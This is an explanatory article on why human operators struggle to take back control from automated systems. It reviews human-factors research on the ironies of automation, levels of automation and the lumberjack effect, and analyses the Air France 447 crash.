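# Taking back control from automated systems: why it fails, and why the risk grows with autonomy

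## What a takeover is and why automated systems still need one

A takeover is the transfer of control, or of a single decision, from an automated system to a person. A pilot takes over when the autopilot disconnects, a driver when the car leaves the kind of road its automation can handle, and a plant operator when a process drifts outside the range its controller can manage. Sometimes the system starts the takeover with a signal, called a takeover request, and sometimes the person has to notice without help that something has gone wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worked on takeovers since the 1970s.

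Takeovers are needed because no automation covers every situation. Johnsen, Hoem and colleagues (2019), in *Experiences of main risks and mitigation in autonomous transport systems*, compared road, rail, sea and air, and concluded that when machines take over the trivial functions, people are left with the difficult decisions and the deviations from normal operation. Even their most modest example, St. Olav Hospital in Norway, needs someone on duty. There, 21 robot carts carry food, clothes, medicine and rubbish along fixed indoor routes at about 2 kilometres an hour, which is slower than walking pace. When a cart meets a conflict it cannot resolve, it signals a control room staffed by one or two people, and an operator intervenes from there or walks to the spot.

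### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of what goes wrong is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which explained why a process plant that runs itself can be harder on its operators than one they run by hand. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote it four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. Operators' errors had contributed to the accident, and managers, designers and regulators were calling for systems without operators, according to Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*.

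She argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable and inefficient will automate every task a machine can do, and leave people the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks may not fit together, and often nobody has thought about how to support the person who must do them.

The operator still has to monitor the automation and step in, or fetch someone more experienced, when it fails. Bainbridge doubted that people can do the monitoring. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can watch instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants made operators keep a log to force them to look, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called checking the computer's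 decisions "an impossible task". The owner installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same human judgement that the owner had thought inadequate.

Stepping in is no easier. Manual control depends on timing and on a feel for how strongly the process responds, and both fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills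 of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need an up-to-date mental picture of the plant's state. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to build this picture, but someone who must intervene at once has to act without it.

A person takes over when something is already wrong, which may call for unusual actions, so the job requires more skill and a lighter workload than average. Instead, the operator has less skill and a heavier workload. Reliable systems make this worse because their operators get little of the practice that frequent alarms would provide during ordinary work. The most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may therefore require the greatest investment in training. Simulators help only up to a point, because they can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

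Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies of plant operators, pilots and vigilance, and reported no experiment of her own. She gave reasons to expect takeovers to fail but did not estimate how often they do. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, looked at automation-related accidents since 1983 and judged the problems she named still unresolved. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) go further than Bainbridge. They argue that people improvise to fill the gap between the work designers imagine and the work that has to be done, and they object that engineers treat this variability as a defect. If they are right, a system that leaves its operator idle wastes the ability to improvise, which is the reason it needs an operator.

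### Situation awareness and the loop

An idle operator loses situation awareness, which Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as perceiving the relevant elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. For example, a driver with situation awareness sees brake lights two cars ahead, understands that traffic is bunching, and expects the next car to slow. A driver who has just looked up from a phone may only see the brake lights.

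The other term is "out of the loop". *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) reports the work of an international group of researchers and carmakers who found that they disagreed on what "the loop" was. They agreed that a driver in the loop physically controls the vehicle and monitors the situation, a driver on the loop monitors without controlling, and a driver out of the loop does not monitor, whether or not their hands are on the wheel. The group regarded these as levels of engagement along a continuum, and held that monitoring requires understanding how the situation will develop as well as looking at the road. They wrote in 2018 that more automation was commonly suggested to leave drivers less able to intervene, but that there was still no concrete evidence for this.

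### The stages of a takeover and the time they need

A person who takes over has to notice that a takeover is needed, look in the right place, understand what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then stabilise the machine. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

People fail to notice trouble when the system gives no signal or when automation masks it. A controller compensates for a developing fault for as long as it can, so the trend may not show until it is beyond control. For this reason Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Merat and colleagues also list unnoticed mode changes, in which the level of automation changes without the driver registering it. People can also fail to look at what matters. A driver may skip the mirrors or a pedestrian crossing, and an operator in a large plant can't tell where to look when a mass of red lights is flashing.

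Operators need time to rebuild their understanding, and they may get it wrong. An operator who misunderstands what the automation does and where its limits lie will misread what it has just done. If the operator must then decide quickly, the decision is based on minimal information. Written procedures cover only the faults that somebody foresaw, and Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the plant to provide intelligence. When the operator finally acts, there may not be enough time to work all the controls. Faded skill shows most when the operator tries to stabilise the process. The operator's own corrections can set the process swinging, and those swings are hard to tell from the original fault. Damping them also adds to the workload.

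Researchers most often measure takeover time, which runs from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control input. Johnsen and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 26 seconds. A short takeover time does not prove a good takeover, because a driver can brake before understanding what is happening.

Every stage draws on the same stock of time. The time budget runs from the takeover request, or the first sign of trouble, to the moment when it is too late to act. A takeover can succeed only if

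time to notice + look + understand + decide + act + stabilise < time budget.

The sum is a simplification, because people look and think at once and often go back a step. Even when the condition is met, a person with time to spare can still choose wrongly. But the sum does show how far situations differ. A car at 108 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres a second, so a hazard that becomes visible 150 metres ahead leaves the driver five seconds before reaching it. Bainbridge's manual operators wanted at least a quarter of an hour just to get the feel of the plant.

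She drew a design rule from such differences. If a process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shut-down is adequate. If there is less time, responses that operators have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator can give them more. If a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic, whatever the investment. She concluded that nobody should build the process if an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

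### Levels of automation

The degree of automation is the share of a task that the machine does, meaning which stages it covers, from sensing to acting, and how much of each. Engineers grade it in levels, an idea that EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* traces to Sheridan and Verplank. Johnsen and colleagues describe a general ten-step scale, from fully manual to fully autonomous, and a four-step scale for metros. At the lowest metro grade, a driver runs the train. At the second, the driver watches and stops it in an emergency. At the third, there is no driver but other staff are on board, and at the fourth, the train runs with no staff.

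The usual scale of automation for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by the roles the design assigns to the user, the driving automation and the rest of the vehicle.

| SAE level | Who steers, brakes and accelerates | Who watches the road | Who must be ready to take over |
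|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Nobody; the driver is already driving |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver, with help in steering or speed | Driver | Driver, at every moment |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver, at every moment and without a request |
| 3, conditional | System, in certain conditions | System | A "fallback-ready" user, on request |
| 4, high | System, within a limited domain | System | Nobody within that domain |
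| 5, full | System, wherever a person could drive | System | Nobody |

For takeovers, the important change comes between levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a commentary on the SAE text, gives the rule up to level 2 as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". At level 3 the user may stop watching the road but must stay receptive to takeover requests and evident vehicle failures, and respond promptly, according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. The request might come because a traffic jam has cleared or a snowstorm has begun.

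Even specialists blur the line between levels 2 and 3. A table in *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, by Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, lists constant monitoring as the person's duty at level 3, though that is the duty at level 2. The levels also describe how a system is designed, not how it performs on the road. The level 3 design deliberately takes the driver out of the loop, but Merat and colleagues point out that the driver may in practice have to keep monitoring to respond well to a takeover request.

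### What the person is there to do

The word "operator" covers very different jobs. Some operators, such as the driver of a level 2 car or the safety driver of a test vehicle, watch constantly and must catch errors that trigger no alarm. Others are on call and can do something else until they receive a request. In remote assistance, a person responds to a vehicle's requests for guidance or proposes a path, while the vehicle controls its own motion. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over the link. Staff in a control centre may supervise many machines at once and turn to whichever one needs help.

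These jobs make different stages of a takeover difficult. Constant watching wears out attention, so a person doing it is most likely to fail at noticing the problem. A person on call is alerted to the problem but starts without knowing the situation. A remote operator can learn about the situation only from what the machine transmits. A supervisor of many machines also has to work out which one is in trouble, and two may be in trouble at once.

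Distance can delay a takeover because someone may have to travel to the system first. Hoem and colleagues report that Singapore introduced driverless metro trains in 2003 and monitored them from a control centre, but by 2018 most of those trains had staff on board again. The reason was reliability, since when a train without staff broke down, a driver had to travel to it before anyone could assess the fault. For ships, Hoem and colleagues predict that operators on shore will supervise and step in where necessary, without watching any one vessel continuously, and will need time to grasp a situation before they act. None of the ship projects under review had yet built a shore control centre or planned its work in detail. Hoem and colleagues attribute this to a habit of automating as much as possible and assuming that people can and will monitor the rest.

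Drones have been operated from the ground for longer, and their safety record is poor. Johnsen and colleagues cite US government figures of 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with one for aircraft with a pilot on board, and name badly designed ground control centres among the main causes. But equipment accounts for part of the gap. They also cite a count of 1,000 drone failures, of which 411 began in the power plant and 273 in the ground control system.

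### When nobody takes over

If nobody takes over, some automated systems can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by themselves. For example, a car stops or a ship holds its position. Engineers call the resulting state the minimal risk condition. A level 4 car must be able to reach it unaided. At level 3 this task falls to the user, although Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* notes that the 2021 revision of the SAE text allows for some automated fallback there too. A successful manoeuvre removes the deadline for taking over, so help can arrive in minutes instead of seconds.

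The term "minimal risk condition" overstates how safe the result is. In January 2020 the British standards body defined it as a condition that minimises the likelihood of a collision. By June, the entry in BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defined it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Guidance for new United Nations rules on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and reaching the nearest parking spot as possible end states, some of which are much safer than others. A draft amendment of May 2026 used a more accurate phrase in one table, replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

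Some machines cannot stop. An aircraft in flight has to be kept stable, as Bainbridge noted, and it cannot pull over as a car can. A machine that is able to stop can still get in people's way. At St. Olav, robot carts sometimes locked a lift that staff needed for critically ill patients, and the hospital had to provide duplicate lifts.

### Two claims about autonomy

*Takeover gets harder as autonomy rises.* *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review in *Human Factors*, argues that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators have less situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over when they must. It calls this the automation conundrum. Accidents could still become rarer even if each takeover is less likely to succeed, because a reliable system needs fewer takeovers and a good minimal risk manoeuvre makes some of them less urgent. Johnsen and colleagues,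 for example, found no reports of significant accidents with loss of life on driverless metros, although those trains run on tracks closed to other traffic.

*A control centre can increase the demands on its operators.* They get the cases the machines could not handle, in situations they were not following, and they no longer do the easy work that might have kept their skills fresh. The hope is that one person can look after many machines because each seldom needs help, but the workload depends on how often the machines need help, how many need it at once, and how long each can safely wait.

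## Laboratory experiments: more automation, then a failure

Since the early 1990s, researchers have used much the same design to test whether takeover gets harder as automation does more. Participants learn a task, such as planning a route or keeping a simulated process on target. Some do it by hand, while others work with a computer that gives advice, one that acts unless they object, or one that acts alone. The automation works well for a while, then stops or makes a mistake without warning. Everyone now has to do the task by hand, and the experimenter compares how quickly and how well the groups recover. Some experimenters also measure situation awareness directly by freezing the task, blanking the screens and asking participants what was going on.

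All participants end up with the same manual task, so a difference in their recovery should come from what they were doing before the failure. But a session is far too short to capture the loss of skill over months and years, and most participants are students who have only just learned the task.

### A navigation task with an expert system

Endsley and Kiris reported an early experiment of this kind in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to reach a decision. Participants' control over that decision ranged from making it themselves to leaving it to the program. When the expert system failed, participants had to decide alone, and Endsley and Kiris measured how long they took.

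Slow decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness. Both problems were worst under full automation and less severe at medium levels.

Endsley and Kiris considered whether the participants had lost skill, stopped paying attention, trusted the program too much, or received poorer feedback, but concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who chooses a route has to compare the options and so has the relevant facts in mind, while someone watching a program choose can read the same facts without putting them together. Memory research has found a related result called the generation effect, in which people remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read. At medium levels of automation, the participant still does part of the choosing and keeps part of the benefit.

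If this explanation is right, telling operators to watch more carefully will not solve the problem. A fully attentive monitor would still be slower than someone who had been making the decisions, and lapses of attention would add to the delay.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Researchers expect more automation to improve performance and lower workload while it works, but to make matters worse when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors, which combined 18 experiments.

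The meta-analysts ranked systems by degree of automation, using four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run the infusion pump. The ranking shows which of two systems is more automated, but not by how much.

Most of the original articles did not report how large their effects were. The meta-analysts therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment and computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Leaving aside a correction for ties,

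τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

An experiment with three degrees of automation gives three pairs to compare. If recovery gets worse at each step up in automation, it is worse at the higher degree in all three pairs, and τ is −1. If recovery is worse only at the highest degree and the other two are tied, τ is −0.82 after the correction for ties.

| Outcome as automation rises | Experiments | Average τ | Results of individual experiments |
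|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 unchanged, 1 worse |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 unchanged, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 unchanged, 2 higher |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 about unchanged, 1 better |

In Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, τ was −0.84 for both recovery and situation awareness, and zero for workload. Participants who kept some control therefore stayed better informed without reporting more effort. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, reported a different pattern in a dynamic control task. Situation awareness (+0.60) and workload (+0.80) rose with automation, while recovery hardly changed (+0.03). The two experiments had the same lead researcher and basic design, but their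 results differed on three of the four outcomes.

The averages favour the lumberjack effect, but the evidence is weaker for failures than for routine work. The meta-analysts used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.03 for recovery and 0.049 for situation awareness. Two-tailed tests would have doubled both p-values, putting them above the usual 0.05 threshold. Tau also measures how consistently one ranking follows another, not how large the differences are, so nobody can convert −0.34 into seconds of delay or extra errors.

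The ranking method could also hide real effects, because it treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. In one of the 18 experiments, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do worse with it than by hand (p = 0.14), but that result entered the meta-analysis as zero.

The meta-analysts looked at six experiments that compared automation that only analyzed information with automation that also helped choose the action. In these experiments, the average τ for performance after a failure was −0.90, and the gain in routine performance was also larger than in the full set. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable once the machine takes over choosing the action. This fits the explanation from 1995, since choosing is what keeps a person's knowledge in use.

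However, only two of those six experiments measured recovery, and both came from the Berlin group to which two of the meta-analysts belonged. The loss could plausibly become sharper when automation moves from analysing to choosing, but other groups need to replicate the figure of −0.90 before designers rely on it.

The meta-analysts also rejected the simple advice that medium automation is best. They found no level of automation low enough to improve routine performance without making recovery worse. They advised that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery matters.

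### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that the results would carry over to complex work. In their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear power plant.

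Eight crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. They worked either manually or with one of three versions of a computerised procedure system, each more automated than the last. In every scenario a valve failed to close, and the researchers measured how the crews dealt with it.

More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the valve or change their workload. Their situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction.

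The data came from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Jamieson and Skraaning had already presented it in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), alongside three other simulator studies. In another 2002 experiment, at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after a failure, situation awareness or workload. That experiment is a weak test of how expert crews behave, because the participants worked alone, did not have to use the procedure system, and were mostly engineers, although a table in the same presentation lists them as licensed operators.

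A 2009 study went further and automated a plant's start-up from cold to 50 per cent reactor power, with operators supporting the automation when something failed. The researchers searched the performance data for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop. They counted 127 cases in which operators were in the loop and 17 in which they were probably out of it. Plant experts then examined the 17 cases. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The study did not compare different degrees of automation, so its results bear on whether high automation must cause trouble, but not on whether it makes trouble more likely.

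The remaining study, from 1998, raised the more basic problem of how to measure the degree of automation. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification by calculating it from the number of automatic devices at work, how long each was active, and how much the operators did by hand. Different formulas gave different answers, and almost any classification was possible. The experimenter sets the degree of automation in a laboratory, but in a plant it may have no single value, because dozens of controllers, interlocks and protection systems switch in and out as the work changes.

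### Objections to the nuclear experiment

Wickens and colleagues accepted that their meta-analysis lacked experts in realistic settings, but denied that the nuclear experiment had filled the gap. Their first objection was that the valve had failed, not the procedure system. A working system that helps crews manage faults might well make them better at managing a stuck valve.

Using a valve fault has some merit, because many aircraft accidents have begun with a bad sensor or another fault outside the automation. The automation then worked as designed, and pilots still had to recover. But the nuclear crews' automation kept running while they tried to notice a fault in the plant, which is closer to monitoring than to taking over. An earlier table by Jamieson and Skraaning listed the crews' result under routine performance and left the column for return to manual control blank.

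The second objection concerned how situation awareness was measured. After each scenario, the operators had rated the importance of process parameters. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. By the end of the scenario, a crew might also have worked out what had happened. Jamieson and Skraaning had answered part of this in advance. They said their questionnaire picked up differences between scenarios and had worked well in another Halden experiment. That suggests the questionnaire measures something real, but not that it measures what a person needs at the moment of takeover.

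The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. As automation increased, they reported poorer cooperation with it and more trouble from being out of the loop. The effects were statistically clear and larger than many in this field. Wickens and colleagues thought their opponents had dismissed this evidence too easily. Experts can sense that they are close to losing track before their performance suffers, and they can compensate with extra effort. They can also misjudge themselves, so the ratings are a warning but do not establish what happens after a failure.

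The small number of crews is the most serious weakness. With eight crews, a standard paired comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a very large difference, around 1.2 standard deviations, but could easily miss a more modest loss. Wickens and colleagues noted that the experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it could test only one side of a trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning could fairly reply that other Halden experiments with similar methods had produced the effects their designers expected.

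Small samples also weaken Jamieson and Skraaning's other evidence. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they collected the experiments whose participants were not students and found little sign of the predicted effects. One of these, on routing drones, had six participants. Another, on supervising several drones, had three at each level of automation. In both, the trend was towards worse performance with high automation. Of the five experiments in the table, only the one with air traffic controllers has an entry for return to manual control.

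Later experiments on nuclear emergency procedures, published in 2021, had a different result for situation awareness. They compared paper procedures with electronic and computer-based ones. With the most automated procedures, operators performed well and had a lower workload, but their situation awareness fell.

The lumberjack effect has reasonable support among students doing simple tasks. Researchers have hardly tested experts doing complex work on the part of the effect that matters most for takeover. Jamieson and Skraaning gave good reasons not to assume that the effect carries over to such work, but their results are too weak to show that it does not.

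### Whether levels are the right measure

David Kaber, Endsley's co-author in 1999, has criticised the research on levels of automation. As Jamieson and Skraaning recount, he objected that individual experiments give inconsistent results and that the models treat operators as information processors. How well people work with automation probably also depends on trust and teamwork. He argued that the theory is of little use to designers if it cannot be connected to the performance observed at a given level. He still wanted to keep and refine the levels, because designers find them handy and have nothing better.

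Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with the diagnosis but not the remedy. They wrote that the idea of levels of automation was about 65 years old and that more detail was unlikely to rescue it. They cited a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had given their pilots strict definitions of automation levels and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which do not form a single scale from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

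Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns.

The two sides are partly arguing about different uses. A rank order and an average correlation are little help to a designer who wants to predict how a crew will perform in a new control room. But a designer can use the explanation from 1995 without ranking levels of automation. The designer only has to ask which decisions the person still makes, and whether those decisions keep the person informed about what they may have to take over. This question applies as easily to a cockpit full of separate automatic functions as to a laboratory task.

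### The first failure

In most experiments the automation fails several times in one session. People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, because by then they expect trouble. Averaging over several failures therefore makes recovery look easier than it is for an operator whose system has run without fault for months. The nuclear experiment had this problem too, because each crew went through four scenarios with a stuck valve and was probably not surprised by it after the first.

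Only a few experiments have studied a single, first failure. They are expensive because each participant can be surprised only once and so provides only one observation. Some studied air traffic control in the 2000s, and a few more followed in 2023 and 2024. These experiments have not yet produced an agreed estimate of how much worse the first failure is than later ones.

Laboratory failures can also be harder to anticipate than real ones. Experimenters usually schedule them at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it. Operators in aviation and defence learn which conditions their systems handle badly, and can watch more closely when those conditions arise. Experiments on students may therefore underestimate both how much surprise harms performance and how much experience helps, and nobody knows which error is larger.

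Showing people what the automation is doing, which researchers call transparency, seems to help. A display may show the system's goal, the reasons for its recommendations, and its predictions, including how uncertain they are. Reviews from 2020 to 2024 found that transparency can improve situation awareness and how people use automation, including how they recover from failures.

Many of these experiments involved uncrewed vehicles. In the failures, the automation worked as designed but gave bad advice because a commander had changed the aim, a vehicle was short of fuel, or fog had closed in. A display of the system's reasoning can reveal the outdated assumption in such cases. It is likely to help less when the automation stops, or when it reasons correctly from a false sensor reading and displays that reading as fact. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that better displays reduced the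 loss after a failure, but it included too few experiments to rule out such an effect.

The other obvious remedy is to let people experience a failure of the automation during training, which changes how they use it afterwards. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training, so their participants were less prepared for the failure than operators in a well-run control room would be.

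### When fewer errors come with worse failures

Automation that makes recovery worse can still reduce the total number of errors if it fails rarely enough, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose operators make 10,000 decisions. By hand they get 2 per cent wrong, which makes 200 errors. With high automation, only 0.5 per cent of decisions go wrong while the automation works. When it fails, operators are out of the loop and get half of those decisions wrong. With medium automation the error rate is 1 per cent while it works and 20 per cent when it fails. If the automation fails on a share *f* of decisions, then

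errors = 10,000 × [(1 − *f*) × error rate when it works + *f* × error rate when it fails].

| Share of decisions on which automation fails | Errors by hand | Errors with medium automation | Errors with high automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 102 | 55 |
| 1% | 200 | 119 | 100 |
| 2% | 200 | 138 | 149 |
| 4% | 200 | 176 | 248 |
| 6% | 200 | 214 | 347 |

At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, high automation prevents almost three quarters of the errors. But when the automation fails, operators get 50 per cent of decisions wrong, compared with 2 per cent when they work by hand. Looking only at the failures would therefore make the automation seem dangerous, while looking only at total errors would hide how badly operators handle takeovers.

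The gain disappears when the errors with automation equal the errors by hand. For high automation,

0.005 × (1 − *f*) + 0.5 × *f* = 0.02, so *f* = 0.015 / 0.495, or about 3 per cent.

Operators would do better by hand if high automation fails on more than about 3 per cent of decisions, or if medium automation fails on more than about 5.3 per cent. High automation beats medium automation only when it fails on fewer than about 1.6 per cent of decisions, so the best degree of automation depends on how reliable the system is.

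The calculation treats the error rate after a failure as fixed, but it may rise as failures become rarer, because operators get less practice and expect less trouble. Even if operators got every decision wrong after a failure, high automation would still produce fewer errors than manual work as long as the automation failed on fewer than about 1.5 per cent of decisions.

It also treats all errors as equally harmful. Errors after a failure may do more harm, because something has already gone wrong. If each one does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, and operators again make the wrong decision in half of the failures, the break-even failure rate for high automation drops from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, or one decision in 333.

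## Air France 447: pilots given back an aircraft in trouble

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had probably blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving two copilots to fly the Airbus A330 by hand. The engines and control surfaces worked normally to the end. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

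Experiments can rarely reproduce a case like this, in which qualified operators faced a failure they did not expect and their actions were recorded second by second. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, is based largely on two flight recorders that searchers recovered from the seabed 23 months after the accident.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet and entering a belt of tropical storms. The captain had gone to rest eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who had 2,936 flying hours, was the flying pilot. His colleague on the left, who had 6,547 hours, was monitoring. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced man his deputy and left no instructions for crossing the storms. The flying pilot was worried about them and wanted to climb above the cloud, but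 the air was too warm for the aircraft to climb that high.

In the last few minutes before the autopilot disconnected, the two copilots had adjusted the weather radar, turned 12 degrees left and warned the cabin crew of turbulence. They were actively supervising the flight, but they were thinking about the weather, not the speed sensors.

### Forty-six seconds from cruise to stall warning

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes in which the oncoming air builds up pressure. When ice crystals blocked the probes, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had not slowed down. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, so the autopilot and then the automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode with less protection.

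| Time after autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Starts to roll to the right | Flying pilot takes the controls, corrects the roll and pulls the nose up |
| 5 seconds | Stall warning sounds briefly | Neither pilot identifies it |
| 11 seconds | Nose rising towards 11 degrees | Monitoring pilot calls out the loss of speed indications, then reads warning messages aloud |
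| 18 seconds | Climbing at 6,000 feet a minute | Monitoring pilot soon notices the climb and asks for a descent |
| 31 seconds | Left-hand speed display correct again, at 223 knots | Flying pilot has lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb |
| 46 seconds | Stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds | Flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls up |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots | Flying pilot keeps pulling up |
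| 1 minute 37 seconds | Falling through about 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute; the warning soon stops | Captain returns |
| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | Stall warning sounds again | Flying pilot has begun to push the nose down |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Hits the sea | Nobody has identified the stall |

The blocked probes also made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet. The flying pilot may have seen this and pulled up to regain his cruising level. The BEA found this first pull fairly easy to understand as a reaction to surprise, but had much more difficulty explaining why he kept pulling. He may have been absorbed in controlling the roll, or have begun, more or less consciously, the climb he had wanted earlier. The investigators could not tell which, because he never said what he was trying to do.

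A steep climb trades speed for height. If thrust exactly balances drag, then

new speed = √(old speed² − 2 × *g* × height gained),

where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. An A330 in cruise moves through the air at about 237 metres a second. Gaining 3,000 feet, or 914 metres, would therefore slow it to about 196 metres a second, a loss of 17 per cent. On flight 447 the true reading fell by about a third, from 275 to 185 knots. Thrust was at first too low even for level flight, drag rose as the wings met the air more steeply, and an airspeed indicator reads lower in thinner air.

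A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The flying pilot instead applied full thrust and held the nose about 12 degrees up, which resembles the drill for a stall warning just after take-off. At 38,000 feet, the engines did not have the reserve power they have just after take-off.

### A stall warning that stopped as the stall got worse

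In the A330's normal control mode, computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Flight 447 had lost this protection. The monitoring pilot read out the change of mode, but the flying pilot may not have grasped what it meant. If he still believed the aircraft could not stall, a stall warning would have made no sense to him.

The first stall warning lasted about three seconds. At cruising speed, the normal angle of attack is about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the warning, so turbulence can set it off briefly when there is no danger. Pilots who have heard such warnings, or been told about them, have some reason to distrust the next one.

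The second stall warning was genuine and sounded for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. BEA cited research showing that people under a heavy workload can fail to register a rare sound, especially when it contradicts what they see. An alarm for leaving the assigned altitude had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The speed display normally marks the stall speed with a red and black band, but the band had disappeared along with the speed data. The flight director, a pair of green guidance bars, had also vanished when the speeds failed. The bars had since come back, and when the second warning began they showed a command to climb slightly.

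The stall warning then became misleading. It depends on the angle of attack, which the sensors need enough airflow to measure. To prevent false alarms, the designers had the computers reject that measurement when all three speed readings are below 60 knots. But flight 447 was falling so steeply that the measured speeds dropped below that limit, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was in a deep stall. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he appears to have responded by pulling up, which silenced it again.

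This design fault probably did not cause the accident. By the time the warning first stopped, the angle of attack was over 40 degrees, and BEA doubted that a crew could have recovered unless it was exceptionally determined and clearly understood the situation. The crew had their best chance to recover earlier, when the warning was working as intended but they did not respond to it.

### Control came back because information had failed

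The autopilot disconnected because it had lost data it needed to fly, and the pilots needed the same data. They had to fly by hand at an altitude with little margin for error while working out which instruments were wrong. This was harder than what the autopilot had been doing just before it disconnected.

The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent. Knowing this would have helped the pilots, but the messages on the central screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the automatic throttle. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. Near the end of the 54-second warning, the flying pilot said he had the impression of speed and pulled the thrust back to idle. He may also have taken the shaking of the wings, caused by the disturbed air of the stall, for a sign of excessive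 speed. On an A330 this shaking occurs only near a stall, but the copilots' training had linked it with both stalling and flying too fast.

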